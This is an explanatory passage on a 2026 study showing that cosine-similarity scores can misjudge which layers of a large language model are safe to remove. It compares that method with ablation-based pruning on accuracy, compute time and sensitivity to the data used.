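Researchers also use cosine similarity to decide which layers of a model matter. They score each layer as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations before and after it. A score near zero means the layer hardly changes the activation's direction, so it may seem safe to remove.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that this can fail completely. For any set of distinct labelled texts and any small score, they can construct a model that classifies every text correctly but gets every one wrong without its lowest-scoring layer. Their construction relies on later layers amplifying a small change. For example, if a layer changes the activation from (10, 0) to (10, 0.1), the cosine is 0.99995, so the score is only 0.00005. If a later layer then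 multiplies the second number by 1,000, the result is (10, 100), but it would be (10, 0) without the earlier layer. Other layers can score high by making large changes that don't affect the answer.

Something similar happens in a real model. Layer 16 of OLMo has a low score, but removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. Over the 28 middle layers of three models, higher scores went with larger losses of accuracy, but the correlation was only moderate in Pythia (0.46 in absolute value) and weak in Mistral (0.23) and OLMo (0.15).

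Hinostroza and colleagues also report that cosine similarity gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure is less informative because it counts even errors of one place, and a random ranking of 28 layers would misplace a layer 96.4% of the time. They classify the errors as substantial in 53.6% of cases.

They propose instead removing each layer in turn and measuring the loss of accuracy. They used both methods to remove a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, choosing the layers separately for each of eight tasks. Average accuracy fell from 70.0% for the full model to 67.5% when they chose layers by measured accuracy, and to 59.5% when they chose by cosine.

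Measured accuracy is a less reliable guide to which layers to remove when the test data differ from the model's eventual use. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers this way using C4, a collection of general web text, average accuracy on the eight tasks fell to 50.2%, while cosine similarity gave about 60% whichever data they used. Cosine similarity is also faster, taking about 9 minutes on average compared with 4.6 hours. When they removed a quarter of the layers and then trained the models further, the two methods gave nearly the same results.
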